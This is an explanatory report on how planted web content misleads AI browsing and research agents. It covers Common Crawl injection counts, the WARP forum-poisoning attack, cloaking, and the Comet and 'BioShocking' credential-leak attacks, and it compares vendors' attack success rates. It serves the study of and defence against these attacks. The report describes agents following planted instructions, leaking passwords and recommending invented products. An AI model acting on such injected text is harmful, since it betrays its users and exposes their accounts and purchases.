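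A false market signal can pay even if it misleads only one agent. Suppose the $599 list price leads the desk firm to raise its own price by $30, and 12 customers a month buy from the watched company instead. If the company earns $150 on each desk, it gains $1,800 a month. A fraudster can keep the entire payment because he never has to supply a desk.

### Attempts on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic count of planted instructions. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, most of them variations on a few patterns such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Two reviewers then separated the real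 injections from tutorials, news articles and code samples that only quoted such phrases, and found that 12,075 of the 27,860 matches were real.

These injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The desk firm's agent reads the same 20 pages every day, so its exposure depends almost entirely on whether one of those pages' authors plants an injection. If it read the same number of pages at random, 7,300 a year, it would be unlikely to encounter one. The average for the whole web is also a poor guide to shopping sites. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular websites in general, but raised rates on shopping and job-listing sites even within that group.

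To collect more examples, the researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers. These additions help show what the people who wrote the injections wanted, but they cannot be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched the services specifically for injections.

| Aim of the instruction | Injections | Hosts |
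|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote something or improve its reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain private data | 13 | 10 |

There were 15,387 injections in total, and the rows add up to more because some had several aims. Only about one in ten tried to promote something, by praising a product, demanding a citation or asking for a positive review. Most people who plant instructions seem to be website owners who want AI systems to leave their content alone, and who gain nothing from a recommendation.

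Counts of injections can also exaggerate the number of people involved. The 542 injections that demanded a citation were on two hosts, one of which repeated the same text on 540 pages. Across the whole collection, 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of cases. It is therefore better to count hosts when measuring injections by website operators, who were responsible for 81 per cent of the cases in Common Crawl. Another 18 per cent came from material that outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and under 2 per cent came from comments and other user posts.

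The instructions tend to stay on a page once they are added. Khodayari and colleagues looked up the same pages in the Internet Archive, and 66 per cent of those with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. That fits the idea that keeping an injection in place takes its author almost no effort.

Google also searched Common Crawl, comparing monthly editions of two to three billion pages each. It looked for typical phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious text, and had people review the results. Besides promotion, it found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, a small number of attempts to steal data, and some commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Most looked like the work of individuals experimenting, and Google saw little use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published.

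Google's most widely repeated figure is a 32 per cent rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. The company gave no absolute number, so the rise could have been from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It is also doubtful whether the figure covers the kind of injection a desk seller would use. In its report, Google used "malicious" only for data theft and destruction, and listed promotional injections separately. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* put search manipulation among the malicious cases, which makes the 32 per cent look more relevant to shopping than it may be.

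The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes injections that the company's researchers found by hunting for them on public websites. The attackers' aims included financial fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One injection contained a complete PayPal transaction with instructions for an agent able to make payments. Ten cases found this way show that such text exists, but not how common it is. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, although Help Net Security notes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

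These searches probably missed a lot. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, since a search for known phrases misses unusual wording, many other languages and text inside images. It also misses sites that show the instruction only to AI agents and a harmless page to the archive's crawler. Both studies cover little social media. More important for the desk firm, a search for commands cannot find false reviews, which contain none. The amount of planted evidence on the web remains unknown.

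Companies have also tried to influence AI systems through their users. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, which open the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft collected, the request for a summary also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies hoped this would influence later conversations.

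Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to put whole paragraphs of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a ready-made package for adding the buttons to a website. Its promoters advertise it as a "growth hack" for AI systems.

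Microsoft did not say how many links it examined, so the share that were manipulative is unknown. It also did not report how many assistants stored the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported earlier. The method also depends on a person clicking a link, so the desk firm's morning watch would not trigger it. The cases do show that ordinary companies with reputations and customers to lose are willing to try to manipulate assistants.

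Microsoft and Forcepoint have a commercial interest in the subject because both sell security products, and Microsoft's report includes search queries for customers of its Defender software. Their forecasts of rapid growth therefore warrant some caution. This is less of a concern for the individual cases, which are specific enough for others to check.

### Evidence that the content works

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions they had collected worked. They picked 100 different ones at random, gave the pages containing them to 13 language models in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest, at 8 per cent, when small models received the page as plain text. For proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, it was 0.6 per cent across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed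 out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

These rates apply to a single summary of a single page, so they do not show how often a complete agent would change its searches, recommendation or actions. The sample also included instructions with every kind of aim, and the experiment did not measure promotional ones separately. Those may succeed more often than the average, because an instruction to describe a desk favourably could blend into a summary more easily than an instruction to print random numbers.

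Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* describes how scammers copied the website of the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley after the company ceased to be an independent business. The copies appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, exposing some users to fraud and the theft of their payment details. Researchers suspected that the scammers had deliberately targeted AI systems, but the copies may equally have appeared because they looked convincing and the genuine shop had gone. The scammers benefit either way, but which defence would have helped depends on the cause.

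The best-known success involved the "Apollo-9", an invented fitness tracker that the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV featured in its annual consumer-rights programme on 15 March 2026. According to China Media Project, an industry insider working with CCTV bought the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese e-commerce platform. He used it to make up the tracker's specifications and publish AI-written reviews by fictitious consumers and experts. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that the claims included "quantum-entanglement sensors" and a "black hole-level battery life".

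China Daily reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending the tracker within hours of the upload of little more than a dozen articles. According to China Media Project, one chatbot recommended it within hours and several platforms did so three days later. City News Service reports that the insider asked the models to recommend smart health bracelets, without naming the Apollo-9. Because that market is full of real products, the result is more striking than if he had asked about a name that appeared only in his own articles.

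The televised demonstration was not a controlled experiment. TechRepublic's *China Probe* notes that the broadcast did not name the two chatbots, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same systems. Viewers did not learn how many times the insider had asked, or how many answers left the tracker out, so the same footage could have come from a success rate of 5 per cent or 95 per cent. Because nobody could buy an Apollo-9, the programme tested only the chance of a recommendation, not how many shoppers would have bought one.

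## How planted content reaches the agent

Planted content, however persuasive, can affect an agent only if it enters the text the agent reads. The articles about the invented Apollo-9 tracker, for example, could affect a chatbot's answer only if its search returned at least one of them. The search engine may leave a planted page out of its index or rank it too low, the model may open another result, or the software may cut off the paragraph that matters.

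### Routes into the agent's context

The most obvious way to reach an agent is to publish a page and get it to rank well in search results. Publishers who profit from a high rank keep adjusting their pages as the results change, and language models can now make these edits for them. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, found that a language model was less able to promote a page when the search system ranked pages with a different model from the one editing the page. An attacker who does not know how a search tool works is therefore at some disadvantage.

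A high rank on Google may not be enough either. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) reports that AI search engines strongly favour third-party sources, such as professional reviews, over brands' own pages and social media, and that the domains they cite overlap little with Google's, particularly for products. A desk maker therefore has a reason to place its claims on a site that looks independent. Some attackers can avoid competing for rank. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey of 34 studies, that advertisements and compromised search tools can put entries straight into the results.

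When an agent works from search snippets of about 25 words each, a 13-word sentence added to a snippet makes up about a third of what the agent reads about that page. But the search engine chooses the snippet, and it may not include the added sentence.

Attackers who post on public forums and wikis don't have to get their own pages to rank in search results. For example, a popular thread about standing desks may already appear near the top of the results, and anyone with an account can add a comment to it.

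In a monitoring task, the user has already chosen the pages the agent visits, so an attacker does not have to lure it to a new one. The desk firm's agent opens the same five forum threads every morning, and a new comment in any of them reaches the model the next day if the software extracts it and no moderator deletes it first.

Links are a less certain route. A forum comment might say that full motor test results are on another site. If the agent follows the link, it reads a page that didn't have to rank in search results and can hold far more text than the comment could. An old link on a respectable page can also lead to planted content if someone has bought the lapsed address it points to.

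### Recurrence and the WARP attack

Zhang and colleagues built an attack called WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning) that uses public forums and wikis. An attacker cannot predict an agent's queries but has little need to when different queries keep returning the same pages. To measure how often this happens, the researchers put 176 questions in 11 topic clusters to the open research agents STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Each cluster reworded one to three questions, such as how to cancel an internet contract or which antivirus software is best. They picked topics where public discussions were likely to turn up and manipulation could do harm, so the results do not represent web searches in general.

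User-generated pages made up 17 to 23 per cent of the addresses that the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. The recurrence of a page is the share of a cluster's questions for which the agent retrieves it:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieved the page ÷ all questions in the cluster

If the desk firm asked about motor warranties in 11 ways and the same forum thread came up for eight of them, the thread's recurrence would be 73 per cent. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 100 per cent. For each of the three agents, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions.

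The attacker looks for such a page, writes a short passage that suits the whole topic, and posts it there. Zhang and colleagues simulated the posting to avoid putting false content on the live web. Their software sat between the agent and the search engine. When a search returned the chosen page, the software added a passage promoting an invented product, restaurant or service; otherwise it did nothing. The experiment therefore measured exposure, which earlier GEO studies largely assumed by using fixed sets of search results.

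In the main test, the agents received only snippets, and the added text was about 13 words long. The researchers recorded how often the agent received that text and how often the finished report named the invented product. The two are related by

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

For Co-STORM, with one altered page per cluster, the agent would receive the planted sentence in 60.6% of runs and name the product in 50.6% of those, or about 30.7% of all runs. The formula leaves out mentions without exposure because the products did not exist, and no report named one unless the agent had received the planted sentence. Some reports would mention a real desk without exposure, and a researcher would have to subtract those.

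| Added text | Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 words in the snippet of one page | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| 13 words in the snippets of three pages | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
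| 130 words at the end of three full threads | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51 per cent of reports cite the planted text. In the detailed results, that range is the share of exposed runs in which the report named the product. Across all runs with one altered page, the share was 22 to 37 per cent.

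Any report that contains the product's name counts as a mention, even if it doesn't endorse the product. One published example calls an invented dating app the top choice for divorced men over 50. Another recommends an invented Mexican restaurant, but only after several real ones.

With full threads, the planted passage made up between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent of everything the agent retrieved. Zhang and colleagues compare these results with those for a single snippet and find that two of the agents were only modestly less likely to mention the product after exposure. The test with three snippets is a fairer comparison because it altered the same number of pages. For all three agents, the chance of a mention after exposure was 9 to 12 percentage points lower with full threads than with three snippets, a far smaller drop than the volume of surrounding text would suggest.

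Results varied greatly by topic. In the single-snippet test, STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in every exposed report and an invented cryptocurrency in none. The researchers suspect that the model was more sceptical of an unknown currency. In the cluster on vacuum cleaners, Co-STORM named the invented product in only 14 per cent of exposed reports and STORM in only 18 per cent, perhaps because a question about two named products leaves less room for a third than a question such as "which standing desk is best?" Several clusters had only 11 questions, so a single report can change these percentages by nine points or more.

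Questions about supplements for building muscle or losing weight almost never exposed the agent to planted content, because few user-generated pages recurred. Exposure was higher in a later experiment on more obscure supplements. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their forums. Zhang and colleagues then took 460 questions from such communities, all about substances with little or no authoritative evidence, and ran them through Co-STORM with altered snippets. The agent received the planted text in 99 runs (21.5 per cent) and named a nonexistent supplement in 46 reports (10 per cent). One explanation for the higher exposure is that health authorities and other established sources cover the common supplements, leaving forum posts to fill the gap for obscure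 ones.

### How far the results carry over

GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, wrote all the reports in these experiments. A stronger model might be more suspicious of a product that only one comment mentions, but the experiments did not test this. The researchers also assumed that the search engine had indexed the planted comment, that moderators had left it up and, in the snippet tests, that it appeared in the snippet. On the other hand, they put the text at the end of the thread, where software is most likely to cut it off, whereas a real attacker could try to get it voted to the top.

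The researchers did not run the attack on commercial systems, but they put the same 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research and examined the citations. User-generated pages accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1 per cent), and one YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract appeared in answers to 19 questions. Only three of the OpenAI system's 748 citations (0.4 per cent) were to such pages. This suggests that OpenAI's system is much less exposed to the attack, but an agent can read a page without citing it, so user-generated pages may make up a larger share of what both systems retrieve. Luo and colleagues found no end-to-end poisoning test of a commercial product in any of their 34 studies.

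Field evidence partly fills this gap. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor. Starting from the accounts that published the articles, they searched for other clients' names and found 3,755 accounts on three platforms that appeared to coordinate in publishing paid promotion. They then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, shopping questions, and traced between 4.5 and 20 per cent of the cited pages they could retrieve to this network. The lower figure counts only pages by known accounts, while the upper one includes any page that names the client, even genuine coverage. The network's articles targeted these questions, so the share for an average question is presumably smaller.

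Commercial assistants retrieve paid promotion from public platforms, and the people who write it do not need a human audience. The network's accounts on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, had a median of nine followers. The study cannot show what the assistants would have recommended without the articles.

### Whether many searches protect an agent

An agent that runs dozens of searches can be harder to fool than a person who reads the first three results, but only if the searches return different pages, so that accurate pages outnumber a planted one, and the accurate pages keep the planted claim out of the answer.

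Recurrence counts against the idea that the pages will differ. More searches also give a planted page more chances to appear. If each search had an independent chance p of returning it, the chance that at least one of n searches did so would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each search has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the agent to planted content, eight independent searches have a 57 per cent chance. Searches on one topic are not independent, so the increase is usually smaller, but an extra search cannot undo an exposure. In the WARP experiments, STORM retrieved the most addresses per question (28.4) and had the highest exposure in every test in the table. But OmniThink, which retrieved the fewest (5.9), had higher exposure than Co-STORM, which retrieved 12.5, in both tests with three altered pages, so the number of addresses explains at most part of the difference.

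Pages at different web addresses may also come from the same author. Tang and colleagues asked Wenxin, an assistant from the Chinese company Baidu, to rank road-bike brands. In two of three runs, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as king. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. The network had published 1,185 articles naming that brand since June 2024. A user could easily mistake such a long list of references for a broad survey of opinion.

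Pages that compete for the same searches grow more alike, even when they have no common author. Nachimovsky and colleagues describe earlier research in which publishers copied whichever page ranked first, and this copying made the collection less diverse.

The other half of the argument is stronger. In the full-thread test, honest pages made the report somewhat less likely to mention an invented product, and they may keep the product out of first place even when the report names it. How much they help depends on who else has written about the subject. A question about a common supplement brings up established medical sources, but a question about an obscure desk motor may bring up little except the planted comment.

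### Pages that only agents receive

With cloaking, the server compares each request with a list of signs that the visitor is an AI agent. If enough of them match, it sends a version of the page that contains the planted content. Otherwise, it sends the ordinary page.

Some signs of an agent arrive with its request for a page. The user-agent header, a line of text that names the visiting software, may identify a chatbot. The network address may belong to a data centre, and the opening message of an encrypted connection varies with the program that sends it. Once the page has loaded, a script can look for properties that automation tools set in a browser. Typing and mouse movements take longer to observe, so they can affect the next page but not the first.

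Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents to a set of test sites and could tell all of them apart from people and from one another without analysing their behaviour. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in their ordinary chat form were the easiest to recognise, because they typically fetch pages with simple requests that run no scripts. Features meant to disguise an agent often made it more conspicuous. But the human visits came from only two of the researchers' computers, which may partly explain why technical traits were more useful for detection than in the FP-Agent study, for which Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq recruited 56 students using their own machines. The FP-Agent paper also notes that an agent running on the user's own computer may have an ordinary browser's user-agent header and a home network address, so simple checks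 miss it.

If a site serves the agents' version to a person by mistake, that person may notice the deception. A cautious owner could therefore cloak only for agents that identify themselves. An owner may also be able to work out which language model is behind an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) investigates whether an agent's actions on a page reveal its model, and warns that an attacker who knows the model could write text to exploit its weaknesses.

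The security company SPLX tested the simplest kind of cloaking in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). It put CVs for five fictional job candidates online and set up one page to check the user-agent header. People saw a modest CV, while AI visitors received inflated job titles and achievements. Atlas gave that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the CVs that people saw as local files, she got 26 and came last. The other four scores stayed the same, which suggests that switching from web pages to files made no difference. Still, SPLX sells AI security and published only one score per candidate for each condition.

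*A Whole New World* describes a test site that showed people technical documentation but showed agents a demand to authenticate themselves with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with each of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though the paper does not report the number of attempts. Both demonstrations show that cloaking can work, but not how many sites use it.

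A person who checks the agent's work later will usually find nothing wrong with the cited page. The citation leads to the correct address, but the server sends the ordinary page because the person's browser sends a different header, connects from a different network and shows no signs of automation. If the desk firm's report lists a ten-year warranty for a rival's motor and the owner sees two years on her phone, she may conclude that the model made a mistake. The firm has evidence against the site only if it saved the page as the agent received it.

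### Ordinary reasons for different pages

Most differences between what an agent sees and what a person sees have innocent causes, such as a different location, account or settings. The useful comparison is with a person for whom all three are the same.

| Practice | What the agent receives | Would that person receive it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Regional price | The price for the place its request comes from | Yes |
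| Personalised page | Member prices or recommendations based on the account | Yes |
| Bot blocking | A refusal, or a test to prove it is human | Usually not |
| Decoy pages | Material meant to waste a bot's time | No |
| Cloaking to deceive | A false page that passes for the ordinary one | No |

Regional and personalised prices are usually lawful, but they can lead to a wrong number in a report. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT's cloud agent always visited their sites from the European Union, while two other cloud services sent many of their visits through home connections in the United States. An American shop's agent could therefore record a European price even though nobody meant to mislead it. What a site loads also depends on cookie choices, and *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) notes that agents often accept cookie banners on the user's behalf.

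Website owners may block bots for reasons other than deception. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), in mid-2025 OpenAI's crawler fetched about 1,700 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, compared with about 14 for Google's. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries over 16 per cent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that 46 per cent of the sites it examined checked for browser properties that only automated browsers have. Such a check is weak evidence of the owner's intentions, since a site can use the same test to block bots or to show them different content (cloaking).

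An agent that is blocked receives an error or a puzzle, so it can report that it could not read the page. Decoys are harder to classify. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) mentions websites that serve misleading content to bots they detect, and Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth sends suspected bots to AI-generated pages designed to waste their time and computing power. The site's owner may only want to stop unauthorised copying and gain nothing from what the reader concludes. But if the desk firm's agent mistakes a decoy for a product page, its report will be just as wrong as if the owner had meant to mislead the reader.

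Comparing what the agent sees with what a person sees can also miss deliberate deception. Suppose a rival recognises the desk firm's office network and shows a price of $599 to both staff and agents who visit from it, while other shoppers see $549. An employee who checks the agent's report from the office will also see $599 and conclude that the report is correct. She would have to use another network, such as her phone's mobile connection, to see the lower price.

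## Instructions planted in web pages

Planted text can influence an agent as evidence or as an instruction. An instruction is easier to write because it doesn't have to be believable. Greshake and colleagues named this use of planted instructions "indirect prompt injection" in 2023. In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules.

### Why a model may obey a page

If s stands for the developer's instructions, u for the user's request and d for the text of a page, the model's input is

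x = s ⊕ u ⊕ d

and the model calculates the probability of each possible next word from the whole of x. No part of that calculation reserves the power to set the task for s and u. A well-trained model usually ignores commands in d, but this is a learned tendency, and it may have exceptions that nobody has found yet.

An agent that ignored every command on a web page would fail at many ordinary tasks. A shop may tell visitors to choose a frame size before the price appears, or to add $40 for delivery to Alaska, and the agent has to follow these directions to get the right price. If a firm's owner asks the agent to order a part according to the supplier's instructions, she authorizes it to follow the directions on the supplier's page for that order. The agent can therefore be right to follow one command and ignore another phrased the same way, depending on what the user wanted.

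The security specialist Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that blocking specific cases is getting much easier. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

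### Carriers and effects

An instruction can be visible on the page, for example in a product review, a forum comment or the location field of a calendar event. The attacker may disguise it as a notice from the site's administrators or attach it to a button. An instruction can also be hidden in white text on a white background, in comments in the page's code, or in other elements that a browser does not display. Hiding the text keeps people from noticing and deleting it, but the attack then works only if the agent reads the page in a form that includes the hidden text.

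An instruction planted in the desk firm's 20 pages could do several kinds of damage. A rival could use its product page to tell AI readers to describe its warranty as the longest on the market, and the morning report would repeat the claim. A forum commenter could tell them not to mention a certain brand. The report would then omit that brand, and the owner would have little reason to be suspicious, since every remaining sentence could still be true. An attacker could also claim that the price list has moved and that the agent must open another address to see it. From then on, the agent would be reading pages the attacker wrote for it.

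Most instructions planted on the open web are much less effective than this, and models rarely obeyed the ones that Khodayari and colleagues tested. Researchers who test browsing agents generally write or refine their instructions to succeed, so their results show what a capable attacker could do, not what an agent usually encounters.

### Attacks on browsing agents

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack they demonstrated in 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's browser. A user opened a Reddit post and clicked a button to summarise it. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet's assistant followed the instructions without further input from the user. It looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time password for the user's Perplexity account, read the password in the user's open Gmail account,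 and posted the address and password as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

Chaikin and Sahib found that the attack worked because Comet passed part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Perplexity's first fix, two days after the report, was incomplete. A later fix appeared to work, but after publication the researchers found that it was incomplete too. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Their demonstration shows that the attack could succeed, but it does not measure how often.

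Measuring how often an attack succeeds requires running the same task many times. The live web is poorly suited to this because pages change and a misled agent can do real harm. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes testing Chrome's auto browse feature on thousands of simulated websites instead. The simulated sites appear under real web addresses because a model that suspects a test may behave differently.

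In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 18 ordinary tasks, such as checking a calendar or browsing products, on copies of real sites including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. They wrote the planted instructions by combining each of seven techniques for persuading people, such as an appeal to authority, with each of five for manipulating language models. Testing the resulting 35 templates on every task took 630 runs for each of six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to the attacker's site.

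The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25 per cent. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-5, 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 43 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A low rate does not always mean a model resisted. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in only 17 per cent of runs, but it may have been too weak to follow any instructions reliably, since it completed only 22 per cent of the tasks when nobody attacked it. In 639 runs, agents that had read the injected text kept going until they reached a limit of 35 steps. Such a run could leave the desk firm without its morning report whether or not the agent clicked.

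Injections that used buttons worked more than three times as often as those that used links, and mentioning the user's task raised the success rate up to nearly sixfold. A monitored company that sees the desk agent in its server log every morning can guess the task well enough to mention it. The company may not need to know which model the firm uses. On average, the other models fell for 82.5 per cent of the attacks that fooled GPT-5, compared with 39.1 per cent of those that fooled DeepSeek-R1. An attacker can therefore develop injections against the most resistant model and expect many of them to work on others.

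TRAP used fixed templates, whereas a determined attacker would learn from failures. Syros, Rose and colleagues, in *MUZZLE*, automated that process in a simulated web of connected applications. Their system works as follows:

1. It runs the target agent on a harmless task and records which parts of each page the agent attends to.
2. It puts a placeholder in the most promising spot and runs the agent again to see how the model reasons about it.
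3. It writes an instruction to suit that reasoning and tries the whole attack.
4. If the attack fails, it uses the record of the attempt to choose another wording or another spot.

The system found 44 attacks across four web applications, ten attack goals and three language models. Three of the attacks began in one application and caused harm in another. Because 44 is a count of attacks found, it can't be compared with TRAP's 25 per cent success rate. An attacker has to observe the traffic between a copy of the agent and its model to develop an attack, but needs only an ordinary user account on the website to carry it out.

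Some attacks also don't look like orders until late in the run. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes "BioShocking", a technique that the browser-security company LayerX tried on six agentic browsers and plugins. LayerX built a page with a puzzle that rewarded deliberately wrong answers. Once an agent had accepted that the usual rules did not apply, the next step in the game was to open another page and copy a piece of text. That page redirected the agent to the user's private code repository, where the text was a set of login credentials. All six agents copied the credentials and sent them to the attacker. The credentials were in a harmless file that LayerX had planted for the test.

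According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas (since withdrawn), Anthropic's attempted fix failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. LayerX's six-out-of-six result is striking, but it concerns only one attack, and LayerX sells protection against such attacks. Earlier in the year, University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers and found that in four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another website, as Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) recounts. Browsers have prevented websites from directly reading each other's data since 1995.

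### What the developers' figures count

Developers now publish much lower rates for their newest models. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in July 2026, no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model's successor, Opus 5.5, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent on a mixture of coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios. That test comes from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to measure how well they resist.

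These rates are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser use, improved safeguards on | Successes among the attacks the model encountered, with 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, safeguards on | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
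| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use | Successes across 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | At least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI, safeguards on | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |

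The number of attempts matters a great deal. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's Gray Swan results as 4.7 per cent for a single attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once in 99 per cent of cases. The real figure is lower, probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others give way quickly. If pᵢ is the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario i, and there are m scenarios, the average for k attempts is

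(1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

This average rises quickly at first, as attacks succeed in the weak scenarios, and then levels off. However, an attacker targeting the desk agent faces a particular agent doing one task, and that scenario may be among the weak ones.

The measured rate depends as much on which attacks are used as on the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's report and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's, so the two companies cannot have used identical conditions. Astra's 8.5 per cent in OpenAI's report and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent in Anthropic's therefore do not establish that Astra is just over four times as vulnerable. Scaling Astra's rate down by the ratio of Sol's two scores gives about 6.3 per cent, still higher than Opus 5's, but the same ratio may not apply to a different model.

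No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios, which is encouraging for anyone who runs a browsing agent. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, though, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The sample was not random, because Anthropic could include only the kinds of attack it had thought of, and a trick like LayerX's puzzle might not be among them.

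The larger problem for the desk firm is that the tested attacks had different goals from a seller's. OpenAI describes the Gray Swan scenarios as attempts to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or send money without permission. A seller's request for a kinder description of a desk looks much more like ordinary summarising. A model might refuse every instruction to transmit a password and still follow an instruction to mention a product first. The low rates for harmful actions are therefore weak evidence of how often promotional injections would succeed.

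Several widely quoted results are for models that their makers have since replaced. They include Opus 4.5's 63 per cent, the TRAP rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and figures for Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in early 2026. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, while all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. The gap between the two settings is still a reason not to apply results from coding environments to browsers.

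A firm that reads the same pages every morning has good reason to use a cheap model, but cheap models are sometimes easier to hijack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 roughly matches Anthropic's larger models on some injection tests but is less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's. Most of its remaining weakness is in operating graphical interfaces.

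### Defences and their costs

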